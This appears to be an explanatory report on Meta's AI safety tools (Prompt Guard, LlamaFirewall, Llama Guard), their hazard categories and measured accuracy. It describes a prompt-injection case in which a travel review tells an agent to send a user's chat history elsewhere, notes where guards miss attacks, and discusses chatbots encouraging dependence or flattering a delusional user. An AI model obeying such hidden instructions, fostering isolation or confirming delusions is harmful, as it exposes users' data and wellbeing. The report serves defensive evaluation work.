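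Meta narrowed the task in the second version of Prompt Guard. The model card for the April 2025 release, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, explains that Meta dropped the separate injection label because it found the label's objective "too broad to be useful". *LlamaFirewall*, a paper from Meta's security researchers (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), adds that the first version raised too many false alarms when it had no information about the user's aims. For example, the words "forward this to the finance team" in an email may be an attack on an AI assistant or exactly what the user wants done. Version 2 therefore labels text as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. It can still catch such an attempt inside a web page, but a hidden instruction that sounds like an ordinary request may fall outside its scope.

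Within this narrower scope, Meta reports that version 2 caught 97.5% of attacks, up from 21.2% for version 1. Meta compared the versions on a private test set, with each model's threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

The 21.2% figure seems inconsistent with the high rates Meta had published for version 1, partly because the tests used different data and thresholds. According to Meta's card, version 1 scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless prompt 98.7% of the time, compared with 99.8% for version 2. Version 1 therefore ranked most prompts correctly but gave a small number of harmless prompts some of the highest scores. A deployer who wanted few false alarms had to set the threshold above those scores, so most attacks went undetected. Meta attributes version 2's improvement to a new training objective that penalises overconfident scores on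 harmless text.

Meta also released a smaller model with 22 million parameters, which caught 88.7% of attacks in the same test. On a data-centre graphics processor, it checks a passage in about 19 milliseconds, compared with 92 for the larger model. Meta tells developers to move from version 1 to version 2 and suggests the smaller model for English-only products with limited hardware. Both models read at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time, so developers have to split longer documents and check each piece. Meta warns that attackers may find ways around both Llama Guard and Prompt Guard.

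### Code Shield

Code Shield checks the programs that a language model writes. It uses static analysis, which examines a program's text for known mistakes without running it. One common mistake is to paste a user's input straight into a database command, which lets a malicious user add their own commands. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe a coding assistant that copies this mistake from a popular web page. Code Shield rejects the program, and the assistant rewrites it until it passes.

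The rules cover more than 50 types of weakness across seven programming languages. A fast check takes about 60 milliseconds, and only code that looks suspicious gets a fuller analysis, which takes around 300 milliseconds. In Meta's own products, about 90% of cases need only the fast check.

To measure Code Shield's accuracy, Meta's researchers labelled 50 pieces of model-written code by hand in each of several languages. Code Shield found 79% of the insecure pieces, and 96% of the pieces it flagged were insecure. Its rules look for recognisable patterns, so it is more likely to miss flaws that depend on how the rest of the program works.

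Code Shield uses rules that people wrote and contains no language model, so unlike Llama Guard, it does not inherit a chat model's blind spots. But it can find only the weaknesses its rules cover.

### CyberSecEval

CyberSecEval only tests models. It uses the same detector as Code Shield to measure how often they suggest insecure code, so a deployer cannot rely on that test to find insecure code that Code Shield misses.

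Version 2, in April 2024, added tests for prompt injection and for misuse of a code interpreter, a tool that lets the model run programs. It also included puzzles in which the model has to find and exploit a flaw in software. Version 3, in July 2024, tested whether a model would make an attacker more capable. Version 4, in April 2025, added tests of defensive work, such as repairing vulnerable code.

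Meta published results for Llama 3 on many of these tests. Prompt injections succeeded against the 405-billion-parameter model 21.7% of the time, so a deployer might want Prompt Guard in front of it. On average, Llama 3 was easier to attack this way than GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, but harder than Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

Meta's tests of how much Llama 3 could help attackers were mostly reassuring. In a simulated ransomware attack, the 70B and 405B models were good at mapping a network, but the 70B model failed to break into the target machine in 20 attempts, and the 405B model failed in 23. Meta also had both models write phishing messages tailored to invented victims. Llama 3 70B played the victims and judged the attempts, scoring 24% of the 70B model's and 14% of the 405B model's as successful. Because a model filled both roles, these rates are weak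 evidence of the danger to people.

Meta tested whether Llama 3 405B helps human attackers by recruiting 62 of its own staff, half of them security experts. They tried one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and the model. The model made no significant difference for either experts or novices. Because everyone used the model in the second challenge, practice should have made it look more helpful than it was, which strengthens the finding. But a study of this size could miss a modest effect, and the result applies to a model from 2024.

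### LlamaFirewall

In April 2025, Meta combined several of these tools in LlamaFirewall, a free framework for protecting AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by browsing websites, sending messages or editing code. An agent that follows a hidden instruction may take a harmful action, not just write harmful text as a chatbot might. LlamaFirewall passes an agent's inputs, reasoning and outputs through a series of scanners, and the developer decides what happens when one finds a problem. Meta uses the framework in its own products.

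LlamaFirewall comes with three scanners: Prompt Guard 2, Code Shield and a new, experimental one called AlignmentCheck. Developers can add their own by writing a search pattern or a prompt for a language model.

AlignmentCheck is a large language model that compares an agent's reasoning and actions with what the user asked for. It is meant to catch hidden instructions that Prompt Guard 2 may miss because they contain no explicit override. Chennabasappa and colleagues give the example of an agent planning a beach holiday. An attacker has hidden text in a travel review telling the agent to send the user's chat history to another website. Prompt Guard 2 may recognise the wording and discard the page. If it does not, AlignmentCheck can detect that the agent has switched from planning a holiday to summarising private messages, and LlamaFirewall can halt the agent before it sends them.

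To detect hijacked agents, Meta's researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B or Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the first two Llama 4 models, a prompt with a few worked examples instead of training a special model. They tested the models on a benchmark of simulated smartphone tasks, with 300 harmless scenarios and 300 that contained attacks. The models caught more than 80% of the hijacked agents and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the harmless runs.

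The researchers also tested the scanners on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 realistic tasks for agents. They used recordings of ten language models attempting the tasks, with and without an attack.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

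Together the scanners stopped about 90% of the attacks that had succeeded without them, but also about one in ten of the tasks that the agents would otherwise have completed. The researchers call this loss modest, though it may matter to a company whose customers rely on the agent. Nearly all of the loss comes from AlignmentCheck, which is also much slower because a large model has to read the agent's work as it proceeds. Prompt Guard 2 alone stopped 57% of the otherwise successful attacks, with almost no loss of completed tasks.

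In its model card for Prompt Guard 2, Meta reports a better result on the same benchmark, with 81.2% of attacks prevented. For that test, engineers chose a threshold at which false alarms reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%. The loss was smaller in the LlamaFirewall test, so a less strict threshold there probably explains at least some of the gap.

The 90% figure is probably optimistic for two reasons. First, all the AgentDojo attacks belonged to one narrow family, and because they came from recordings, no attacker could adjust to the scanners. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that Prompt Guard may not be enough against more varied attacks. Second, they scored the results generously, counting an attack as prevented if a scanner flagged the recording at any point. A flag could therefore count as a success even if it came after an agent had emailed someone's private data.

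None of LlamaFirewall's three built-in scanners looks for hate speech, erotica or medical advice, so a deployer who wants to keep those out of an agent's answers needs Llama Guard as well.

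## What the hazard categories cover and leave out

Llama Guard flags hate speech, erotica and medical advice because its default policy names them. That policy is a hazard taxonomy, a numbered list of harm categories with definitions. Because the list is written in words, deployers can read, dispute and edit the values behind the filter. What the list omits matters as much as what it includes, because Meta trained Llama Guard to pass any message that breaks none of the listed rules.

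### From six categories to fourteen

Inan and colleagues presented their 2023 taxonomy as a sample, because companies had no common standard, and did not claim that it covered every risk. Its six categories dealt mainly with crime, violence, sex and self-harm. Meta switched to categories from MLCommons in April 2024, the month the consortium published *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024). *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version of that benchmark, which has 12 hazards.

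Meta cites the full version as the basis for Llama Guard 4. Meta lists elections separately, while MLCommons treats them as a kind of specialized advice. Meta also adds Code Interpreter Abuse, which covers attacks through a tool that runs programs. These two changes bring the guard's total to 14 categories. The old and new lists match only roughly.

| 2023 category | Closest categories in Llama Guard 4 |
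|---|---|
| Violence & Hate | S1 Violent Crimes, S10 Hate |
| Sexual Content | S3 Sex-Related Crimes, S4 Child Sexual Exploitation, S12 Sexual Content |
| Guns & Illegal Weapons | S2 Non-Violent Crimes (for unlicensed firearms), S9 Indiscriminate Weapons |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | S2 Non-Violent Crimes |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | S11 Suicide & Self-Harm |
| Criminal Planning | S1 Violent Crimes, S2 Non-Violent Crimes |
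| None | S5 Defamation, S6 Specialized Advice, S7 Privacy, S8 Intellectual Property, S13 Elections, S14 Code Interpreter Abuse |

Most of the added categories cover harm that can come from answering an ordinary question. An answer about a neighbour, a rash or a polling station can reveal a secret, make an illness worse or keep someone from voting, even if the person asking means no harm.

An MLCommons working group chose the hazards by consensus. Anyone could join, but most members were researchers and engineers, and several Meta employees co-wrote the paper. The group wanted a minimum standard for every region and expected some companies to be stricter. Meta's version differs in small ways that reflect judgments about values. Meta lists prostitution as a sex-related crime, though some countries permit it and the MLCommons definition omits it. MLCommons includes psychological abuse among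 its examples of non-violent crime, but Meta does not.

### How the wording separates safe from unsafe

Four categories have the most influence on what sort of character a chatbot can have.

| Category | What Llama Guard 4's policy forbids in a response | What MLCommons accepts |
|---|---|---|
| S4 Child Sexual Exploitation | Text that would "contain, describe, enable, encourage, or endorse the sexual abuse of children" | Information about child sexual exploitation |
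| S6 Specialized Advice | "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice"; also any claim that dangerous activities or objects "are safe" | Advice that comes with a disclaimer |
| S11 Suicide & Self-Harm | Text that would "enable, encourage, or endorse acts of intentional self-harm", such as suicide, cutting or disordered eating | Information about suicide and self-harm |
| S12 Sexual Content | Text that would "contain erotica" | Clinical descriptions of sex, and encouragement of consensual sex acts |

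The verbs in the category definitions affect what fiction may include. S12 forbids text that merely contains erotica, so a love scene in a novel can break it. The same novel may include a suicide, because S11, like the rule on violent crimes in the tutoring example, does not forbid description. MLCommons also tells its human raters that a character in a story may say things that a chatbot must not say directly to a user.

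Meta's definition of specialized advice is stricter than the MLCommons definition it draws on. MLCommons accepts "Ibuprofen may help, but ask a pharmacist first" because of the disclaimer, but Meta's text has no such exception. The people who labelled Meta's training data may have applied one anyway, so a deployer would have to test whether Llama Guard allows such answers.

Ghosh and colleagues class specialized advice and sexual content as contextual hazards, which are harmful only in some products. Anyone who applies the standard can leave them out. The hypothetical hospital and fiction site needed to switch off these same two categories.

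Meta repeats its warning for Llama Guard 4 that some categories may need current facts, naming defamation, intellectual property and elections. MLCommons avoids part of this problem by telling raters to check whether voting advice carries a disclaimer, not whether it is correct. Raters can apply that rule without looking anything up, but an answer that gives the wrong election date passes if a disclaimer follows.

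### Changing the policy

A deployer changes the taxonomy by editing the text that its software sends with every check. For example, a company that offers adults a companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend or partner, could drop Sexual Content from the list or reword Specialized Advice to permit advice with a disclaimer. It could also add a fifteenth category, Isolation, for responses that discourage the user from seeing friends or family.

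Inan and colleagues tested the first Llama Guard on a policy it had not been trained on, using 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own moderation policy. OpenAI's policy, for example, separates hate from hate that threatens violence. It also has a category for harassment, while Llama Guard's own policy had no specific guidance on it.

The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that are flagged. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall but usually reduces precision. AUPRC combines precision and recall across all thresholds into one number, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

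If the guard's scores rank four prompts in the order unsafe, safe, unsafe, safe, it can catch one unsafe prompt by flagging only the top one, so precision is 1. To catch both, it has to flag the top three, so precision is 2/3. The average of the two values, about 0.83, is a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Classifier and policy | AUPRC on OpenAI's prompts |
|---|---|
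| Llama Guard, not adapted | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with the descriptions and 2 to 4 examples per category | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.856 |

The examples included both unsafe prompts and harmless ones that resembled them. They raised the score by 0.025, while the categories and descriptions raised it by 0.010. With the examples, Llama Guard did slightly better than OpenAI's service on OpenAI's own data. A deployer who adds a category should also write a few examples for it.

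However, the test is weak evidence that the guard could enforce a rule such as Isolation. Llama Guard scored 0.837 before it was adapted, which suggests that the two policies already agreed on most prompts. The test also covered only users' prompts, not chatbots' answers. The figures measure whether the guard separated safe prompts from unsafe ones, not whether it picked the right category. When the researchers scored each category separately, the results were lower, partly because Llama Guard did not distinguish between some of OpenAI's categories.

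If editing the policy is not enough, the deployer can retrain the guard. One test used ToxicChat, a public set of about 10,000 labelled examples from real conversations with chatbots. Llama Guard, retrained on a fifth of the training data, performed about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 7B trained on all of it. Earlier training on one policy evidently made another easier to learn, but the company with the companion chatbot would still have to collect and label its own examples of isolating messages.

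### Four cases at the edge of the list

The hazard definitions don't cover some of a companion chatbot's most important behaviour. The readings below follow the published wording, but a trained guard model may flag more or less than that wording covers.

No hazard category covers romantic role-play that never becomes explicit, such as a chatbot telling an adult user, "I've missed you all day. Come and sit by the fire with me." The message is not erotica, and MLCommons limits its own category to pornography and direct erotic chat. Most people would probably accept that result for an adult who chose the product.

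The same message is much more troubling when sent to a 13-year-old, but under the categories' wording the verdict hardly changes. S4 covers the sexual abuse of children, and affection without sexual content is not clearly abuse, although a cautious rater might see it as grooming. The guard may also have no information that the user is a child, because its standard input has no field for age. Someone has to mention the age in the conversation, or the deployer has to add it.

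The list does not cover a companion chatbot that encourages dependence, for example by saying, "Your friends don't understand you the way I do. Please don't go yet." Threats and intimidation come under Non-Violent Crimes, and a hint that the user should hurt himself would come under S11, but ordinary clinginess comes under neither. Psychological abuse, which is in the MLCommons list, does not quite fit either, because that rule was written for answers that encourage or help with a crime rather than for a chatbot that treats its own user badly.

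Dependence also builds up over weeks, but Llama Guard classifies one message at a time. The Isolation category could catch a remark about the user's friends, but it would miss a long series of affectionate messages that are each harmless. Ghosh and colleagues tested only single exchanges in their benchmark and list the cumulative effects of repeated interactions among the issues it does not address.

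Flattery can seriously harm someone who is losing touch with reality. Suppose a man writes that his neighbours are sending him messages through the television, and the chatbot praises him for noticing what others miss. No category covers that reply. Other categories would apply only after the conversation had already gone badly wrong. Specialized Advice would apply if the chatbot told him to stop his medication, Violent Crimes if it approved of an attack on the neighbours, and perhaps Defamation if it repeated a false accusation against a named person. A new category for "confirming delusions" would be hard to enforce because the guard would have to identify which of a stranger's beliefs are false. That is easy when he reports messages through the television, but hard when he says a neighbour is watching his house, which may be true.

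In the last case, the danger is that a filter blocks a good answer. Suppose a woman writes that she can't see the point of going on, and the chatbot replies, "I'm so sorry. That sounds exhausting, and I'm glad you told me. What has today been like?" Under the 2023 policy, this reply was unsafe. When someone expressed an intention to harm themselves, Inan and colleagues considered "any response other than one that provides links to appropriate health resources" to be inappropriate.

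Under Llama Guard 4's policy, the same reply is safe because it does not enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. The newer rule allows warm conversations that the old one would have cut off, but it also allows those that never mention where to find help. The old rule was unusual because it required something of the reply, while nearly every other category only prohibits content. A deployer who wants a helpline number to appear now has to provide it through the chat model's training, the system prompt or software that responds when the guard flags the user's message.

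### Meta's rules for its own chatbots

Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (14 August 2025) disclosed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document ran to more than 200 pages, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the story. It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

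The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to compliment a child's body. They did not allow it to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable or, in a line that *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes, to describe sexual actions to a child in role-play. Meta's staff had therefore considered romantic or sensual conversation with children, which the public taxonomy leaves unclear, and had decided to permit it.

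Other parts of the standards conflict with the policy Meta gives outside developers. They allowed Meta AI to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, which S10 forbids because it demeans people based on race. They also allowed a false article claiming that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as the article included a statement that the claim was untrue, an exception S5 does not make.

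The correct verdict on the racist paragraph would be "unsafe" under the published policy, but "safe" if a deployer gave Llama Guard the internal standards as its policy. Making a filter more accurate only makes it enforce the policy it receives more consistently. The example is hypothetical, since the Reuters story concerns Meta's rules and does not show that Meta's own products run the public Llama Guard.

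Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the examples involving children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them. He said Meta's policies prohibited sexualized role-play between adults and minors, but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. A better filter might have helped with enforcement, but it would not have corrected erroneous examples in the rules. Global News reported that Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had raised and declined to share the updated document.

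Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and one that produces the material itself. US senator Edward Markey demanded more than new wording, repeating in *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* an earlier request that Meta keep minors away from its chatbots entirely.

Meta first tightened its content rules. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025) reports that the change also covered romantic content. This rule against romantic content for teenagers does not appear in Meta's public taxonomy.

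In October 2025, Meta previewed controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. In January 2026, before releasing those controls, Meta announced that teenagers would lose access to the characters until an updated version was ready, according to Fox Business' *Meta to suspend teens’ access to AI characters amid safety overhaul*. The suspension applied to anyone who had given a teenager's birthday and anyone Meta's age-prediction software identified as a likely teenager. They could still use the general assistant, with what Meta called age-appropriate protections.

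Meta's planned new characters would concentrate on education, sports and hobbies, according to The Hans India's *Meta Pauses AI Character Access for Teens Ahead of New Safety Update*. Unlike a hazard taxonomy, a list of permitted subjects excludes romance without defining it, but a character that talks only about football can still flatter a teenager or encourage dependence.

Meta later added safety measures that involve parents. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) reported in July that Meta would alert parents when a teenager's conversations with its AI suggested a risk of suicide. In October, Meta extended parental supervision to the Meta AI app. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) says the tools are global and let parents restrict what their teenagers do in the app. Engadget's *Meta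 is expanding AI age detection for Instagram teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta is also using age estimation more widely to move users into restricted teen accounts, even if they signed up with an adult's date of birth.

Most of these steps depend on who the user is, which a filter cannot reliably tell from the conversation. A deployer with good age information could send the guard a stricter policy for teenagers than for adults. Parents see less of the conversation than the filter does. Hutchinson (2026) explains in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that parents can see the topics their children have raised but not the messages. A parent might learn that a daughter has been talking about friendship, but not that the chatbot has been telling her she doesn't need any other friends.

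## How accurate Llama Guard is and what it changes in a full system

A guard model can misapply even the right policy. Meta tests Llama Guard alone on labeled text. It also tests Llama Guard as part of a full system, counting the bad answers that still reach the user and the harmless requests that go unanswered. Both results depend heavily on the test. For example, the English recall Meta reported for Llama Guard 3 fell from 93% to about 65% within a year, although the model had not changed.

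### Scores from 2023 and 2024

Inan and colleagues scored the first Llama Guard by area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where a perfect score is 1. On Meta's own test set, it scored 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for responses, compared with 0.764 and 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.728 and 0.699 for the Perspective API. On the public ToxicChat set, which none of the three was trained on, Llama Guard still scored highest, but only 0.626. OpenAI's service scored 0.588 and Perspective 0.532.

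Meta's test set favoured Llama Guard. The test items were a random quarter of the collection that also supplied the training data, so the same red team had labelled both under the same policy. OpenAI and the developers of Perspective had built their services for other policies. The category for guns and illegal weapons is an extreme case. OpenAI's service had no such category, so its score of 0.035 on those prompts is almost no guide to its quality. Random guessing would have scored about 0.02, because the collection held 166 gun prompts and 7,228 safe ones.

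Some of Llama Guard's category scores rest on very little data. It scored 0.842 on prompts about suicide and self-harm, but the quarter of that category set aside for testing is only about 22 prompts.

When Meta compared Llama Guard 3 with GPT-4 in 2024, it put the MLCommons hazard categories into GPT-4's prompt so that both models used the same categories. Llama Guard 3 did better on Meta's internal test, with far fewer false positives. On XSTest, a public test set for excessive caution, it had the same F1 score as Llama Guard 2 and a lower false positive rate.

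F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guard with 90% recall and 50% precision has an F1 of 64%. If two guards have the same F1 on the same data and one raises fewer false alarms, that guard must also catch fewer unsafe items. Llama Guard 3's fewer false alarms on XSTest therefore came with lower recall.

### Llama Guard 4 on a new test set

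In April 2025, Meta published recall, false positive rates and F1 for Llama Guard 4, and how much these differed from the older guards' scores on the same in-house test set. Subtracting the differences gives approximate scores for the older guards. All the figures are for classifying a chat model's responses, not users' prompts.

| Test | Llama Guard 4: recall | False positives | F1 | Older guard: recall | False positives |
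|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% | 65% | 14% |
| Seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% | 45% | 4% |
| Text with one image | 41% | 9% | 38% | 31% | 9% |
| Text with several images | 61% | 9% | 52% | 41% | 10% |

Llama Guard 4 improved in most respects on the older guards, Llama Guard 3 8B for text and the Vision guard for images, though its recall in languages other than English was two points lower. Its 20-point gain on prompts with several images is partly because the Vision guard could read only the last image.

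These scores are much lower than the ones Meta published earlier for the same older guards. In the July 2024 paper on Llama 3, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.1% of unsafe English responses and wrongly flagged 4.0% of safe ones. In other languages, it caught 80.5% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 3.3% of safe ones. The Vision guard caught 92% of unsafe responses in Meta's earlier test, three times the share it caught in the new one.

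In the Llama Guard 4 card, Meta does not discuss the gap. The new items may be harder, or Meta may have changed how it labels them. A different proportion of safe to unsafe text cannot explain the gap, because recall is measured only on unsafe items and the false positive rate only on safe ones.

The averaging may also matter, because Meta gave 13 hazard categories equal weight in the new English figures. Suppose a guard catches 95% of 900 responses about violent crime but only 35% of 100 defamatory ones. It catches 89% of all the unsafe responses, but its average over the two categories is 65%. The 89% figure would be more useful to a deployer who worries mostly about violence than to one who runs a gossip site and needs to know how often the guard misses defamation.

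In-house tests are therefore useful for comparing two guards on the same items, but they are poor predictors of how a guard will perform in deployment. In 2024, a deployer might have expected Llama Guard 3 to miss 7 of every 100 unsafe English responses, whereas it missed about 35 of every 100 on the later test.

### When only 1% of answers are unsafe

Even accurate rates can mislead, because unsafe answers are much rarer in most products than in a test set. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers in English and 1% of them are unsafe. Llama Guard 4, at the rates on Meta's card, would produce these results:

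| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |
| Safe answers | 10,890 | 88,110 | 99,000 |
| All answers | 11,580 | 88,420 | 100,000 |

Only 690 of the 11,580 flags are correct, a precision of about 6%. A company that suspended accounts after a single flag would be wrong about 94% of the time.

In general, if a share *π* of answers is unsafe, and the guard has recall *R* and false positive rate *F*:

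precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

At Llama Guard 4's recall and false positive rate in English, about 14% of all answers must be unsafe for half of its flags to be correct. Meta reported 94.7% precision for Llama Guard 3 in July 2024. By the same formula, that guard's recall and false positive rate at the time imply that about 43% of the test responses were unsafe. If only 1% had been unsafe, the same guard's precision would have been 19%.

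In the example, the filter still reduces the share of unsafe answers that users see from 1% to 0.35%. But it also blocks 11% of the safe answers, which few companies would accept in an ordinary chatbot.

The guard may wrongly flag a smaller share of safe answers in real use. Test sets for guards usually include safe text on sensitive subjects, where a guard is likely to make mistakes, whereas most real answers are about subjects such as recipes, spreadsheets and homework. If the false positive rate on ordinary traffic were 1% instead of 11%, the guard would flag 990 safe answers, and 41% of its flags would be correct. Recall could also rise or fall, because the unsafe answers in a particular product may be easier or harder to recognise than Meta's examples.

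A deployer can estimate precision fairly easily by reading a few hundred flagged answers. Recall is harder because unsafe answers are rare among the unflagged ones. In the example, only one unflagged answer in 285 is unsafe, so a reviewer who read 1,000 would expect to find three or four that Llama Guard missed.

### Tests by rivals and by outsiders

Most published comparisons of guard models come from companies that make one. Mistral released a guard called Shieldstral in August 2026. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with ten other guards on 16 public benchmarks, 13 of them for text. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* gives the average F1 scores on text from Mistral's chart.

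| Guard | Developer | Parameters | Average F1 on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | Mistral | 3 billion | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | OpenAI | 20 billion | 84.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 8 billion | 84.0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Safety | Nvidia | 4 billion | 83.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | 69.1% |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 9 billion | 54.7% |

Llama Guard 4 is larger than three of the four guards that beat it by 14 points or more. It is also older than some of them, and Mistral had the advantage of choosing the test. Mistral's researchers trained Shieldstral on about 45 million text samples from public safety datasets. They kept the test items out of the training data, but a model trained on one part of a public dataset can learn the labelling habits of the people who made the rest. The researchers credit a version trained only on public data with "anchoring benchmark calibration"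 in the final model.

Meta left competitors out of its Llama Guard 4 results, arguing that a direct comparison is not possible because developers typically train rival guards for other policies. Mistral AI accepts part of this argument in *Introducing Shieldstral*, which observes that public safety datasets differ in their harm categories and labels, and that no single set of categories is correct for every product.

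Mistral's results include good evidence for Meta's argument. On English prompts from two multilingual benchmarks, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 56.9%, compared with 91.4% for Shieldstral and 85.6% for Qwen3Guard. One of the benchmarks, RTP-LX, tests for toxicity, which can include insults and swearing. Llama Guard 4's policy forbids attacks on people because of characteristics such as race or religion, but has no category for ordinary rudeness. Language ability probably doesn't explain the low score, since Llama Guard 4 did slightly worse in French, which Meta supports, than in Japanese, an unsupported language.

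Other guards did much better or worse when the policy changed. Calvi and colleagues built a second test in which each check concerns one narrow category and half the examples are harmful in some other way, so a guard cannot do well just by recognising that a message is harmful. On this test's hate and harassment category, ShieldGemma, which came last on the public text benchmarks, scored 86.0%, and Llama Guard 4 scored 74.2%. PolyGuard, which was built for 17 languages, scored 4.0%, compared with 90.1% on English prompts in the two multilingual benchmarks.

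The researchers class Llama Guard 4 as a guard whose policy deployers are not meant to change, which suggests that they ran it with its standard categories. But in Meta's documentation, the policy is part of the input for every check, so a deployer might get better results by rewriting it for each benchmark. Mistral also tested the guards on images and reports that Llama Guard 4 did less well because it is designed to take a conversation as input. Meta does not support using the model on images without text.

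However, Llama Guard 4 caught only 69% of unsafe English responses in the results on Meta's own model card. Policy differences cannot explain this weak result, because Meta designed the test and trained the model to apply the policy used in it. Meta could also compare Llama Guard 4 fairly with Shieldstral and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, using the same method as for GPT-4. Both accept a policy as text, so Meta could give them Llama Guard's policy and run all three models on the same responses.

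*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including Llama Guard 4. None of the three researchers sells guard models, and they point out that an earlier public ranking came from a vendor whose own products led most of its categories. They also criticise testing guards on attack prompts that researchers wrote to break a particular chat model, because the scores then partly reflect that model's weaknesses. HarmBench, which Mistral used in its comparison, is a benchmark of this kind.

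BELLS-O uses its own dataset, which covers 11 kinds of harm, with 100 harmful prompts for each and 300 harmless ones, and excludes borderline cases. The best specialised guards caught 93% to 96% of harmful content with few false alarms. Leading general-purpose models did equally well when asked to judge the same text, but the specialised guards typically ran about five times as fast.

These rates are much better than Llama Guard 4's 69% partly because the prompts were clear-cut. Almost any guard will do better on a plain request for a bomb recipe than on a question about fertiliser storage. On jailbreaks, which disguise the harmful request, general-purpose models usually caught more than the specialised guards, but they were slower, and the closed ones cost 10 to 100 times as much. A deployer with little traffic and a serious jailbreak problem might reasonably pay for one.

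### Llama Guard 3 around Llama 3

A classifier's score does not measure how the guard and the chat model work together. The chat model would have refused some of the blocked prompts anyway, and some of the answers that the guard misses are among the most harmful. Meta's paper on Llama 3 therefore also reports how Llama Guard 3 changed the violation rate and the false refusal rate of the 405-billion-parameter model.

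Meta tested each language or skill with more than 4,000 of its own hostile and borderline prompts, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the results. The results also apply only to the largest Llama 3 model, although most people who download Llama run a much smaller one.

Meta gives the results as changes relative to the model without a guard. A change of −76% in the violation rate means 76% fewer violations, whatever the starting rate. To illustrate the English results, the table below applies Meta's percentage changes to two invented starting rates. It assumes that the model alone violates the policy on 10% of hostile prompts and falsely refuses 10% of borderline ones.

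| Filter | Change in violations | Violations per 1,000 hostile prompts | Change in false refusals | False refusals per 1,000 borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| Input only | −76% | 24 | +95% | 195 |
| Output only | −75% | 25 | +25% | 125 |
| Both | −86% | 14 | +102% | 202 |

Output filtering is the better choice for a deployer who wants only one filter. In the example, it stops almost as many violations as input filtering and adds about a quarter as many false refusals. Adding an input filter to an output filter prevents 11 more violations but causes 77 more false refusals, or seven for each violation prevented. Adding an output filter to an existing input filter prevents 10 more violations and causes only seven more false refusals.

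Doubling the false refusal rate may be a small increase in absolute terms. If the model alone refused only 2% of borderline prompts, using both filters would raise the rate to about 4%. Real traffic also contains different numbers of hostile and borderline prompts. Suppose that 100,000 messages include 1,000 hostile prompts and 5,000 borderline ones, and that the model alone has the same 10% rates of violations and false refusals. Output filtering then prevents 75 violations and adds 125 false refusals, while input filtering prevents 76 and adds 475. These totals leave out harmless prompts that do not look dangerous, which the guard could also flag by mistake.

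The two filters often miss the same violations. If their mistakes were unrelated, the output filter would miss 25% of the 24 violations that got past the input filter, leaving 6, but 14 remained in Meta's test. Both filters are the same model with a slightly different task, which probably explains why a request that gets past one often leads to an answer that gets past the other.

The result also supports the earlier worry that a general test of a guard can make a full system look safer than it is. In the general English test, Llama Guard 3 missed 6.9% of unsafe responses. If it had missed the same share of Llama 3's own bad answers, output filtering would have cut 100 violations to about 7, but it cut them only to 25. The guard may fail to recognize the same kinds of harm as the chat model. The hostile prompts also included jailbreaks designed to defeat safety training, which may have produced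 answers that any guard would find hard to judge. Meta's figures don't show which explanation is right. Either way, a guard is likely to remove a smaller share of a deployed model's bad answers than its recall on a general test suggests.

Llama Guard 3 removed a smaller share of violations in the seven other languages Meta tested than in English. With both filters, the reduction ranged from 48% in Italian to 77% in German. Output filtering alone raised false refusals by only 4% in French and 5% in Italian, and by no more than 14% in any language other than English. It also stopped at least as many violations as input filtering in every language except English and Thai, where it stopped slightly fewer.

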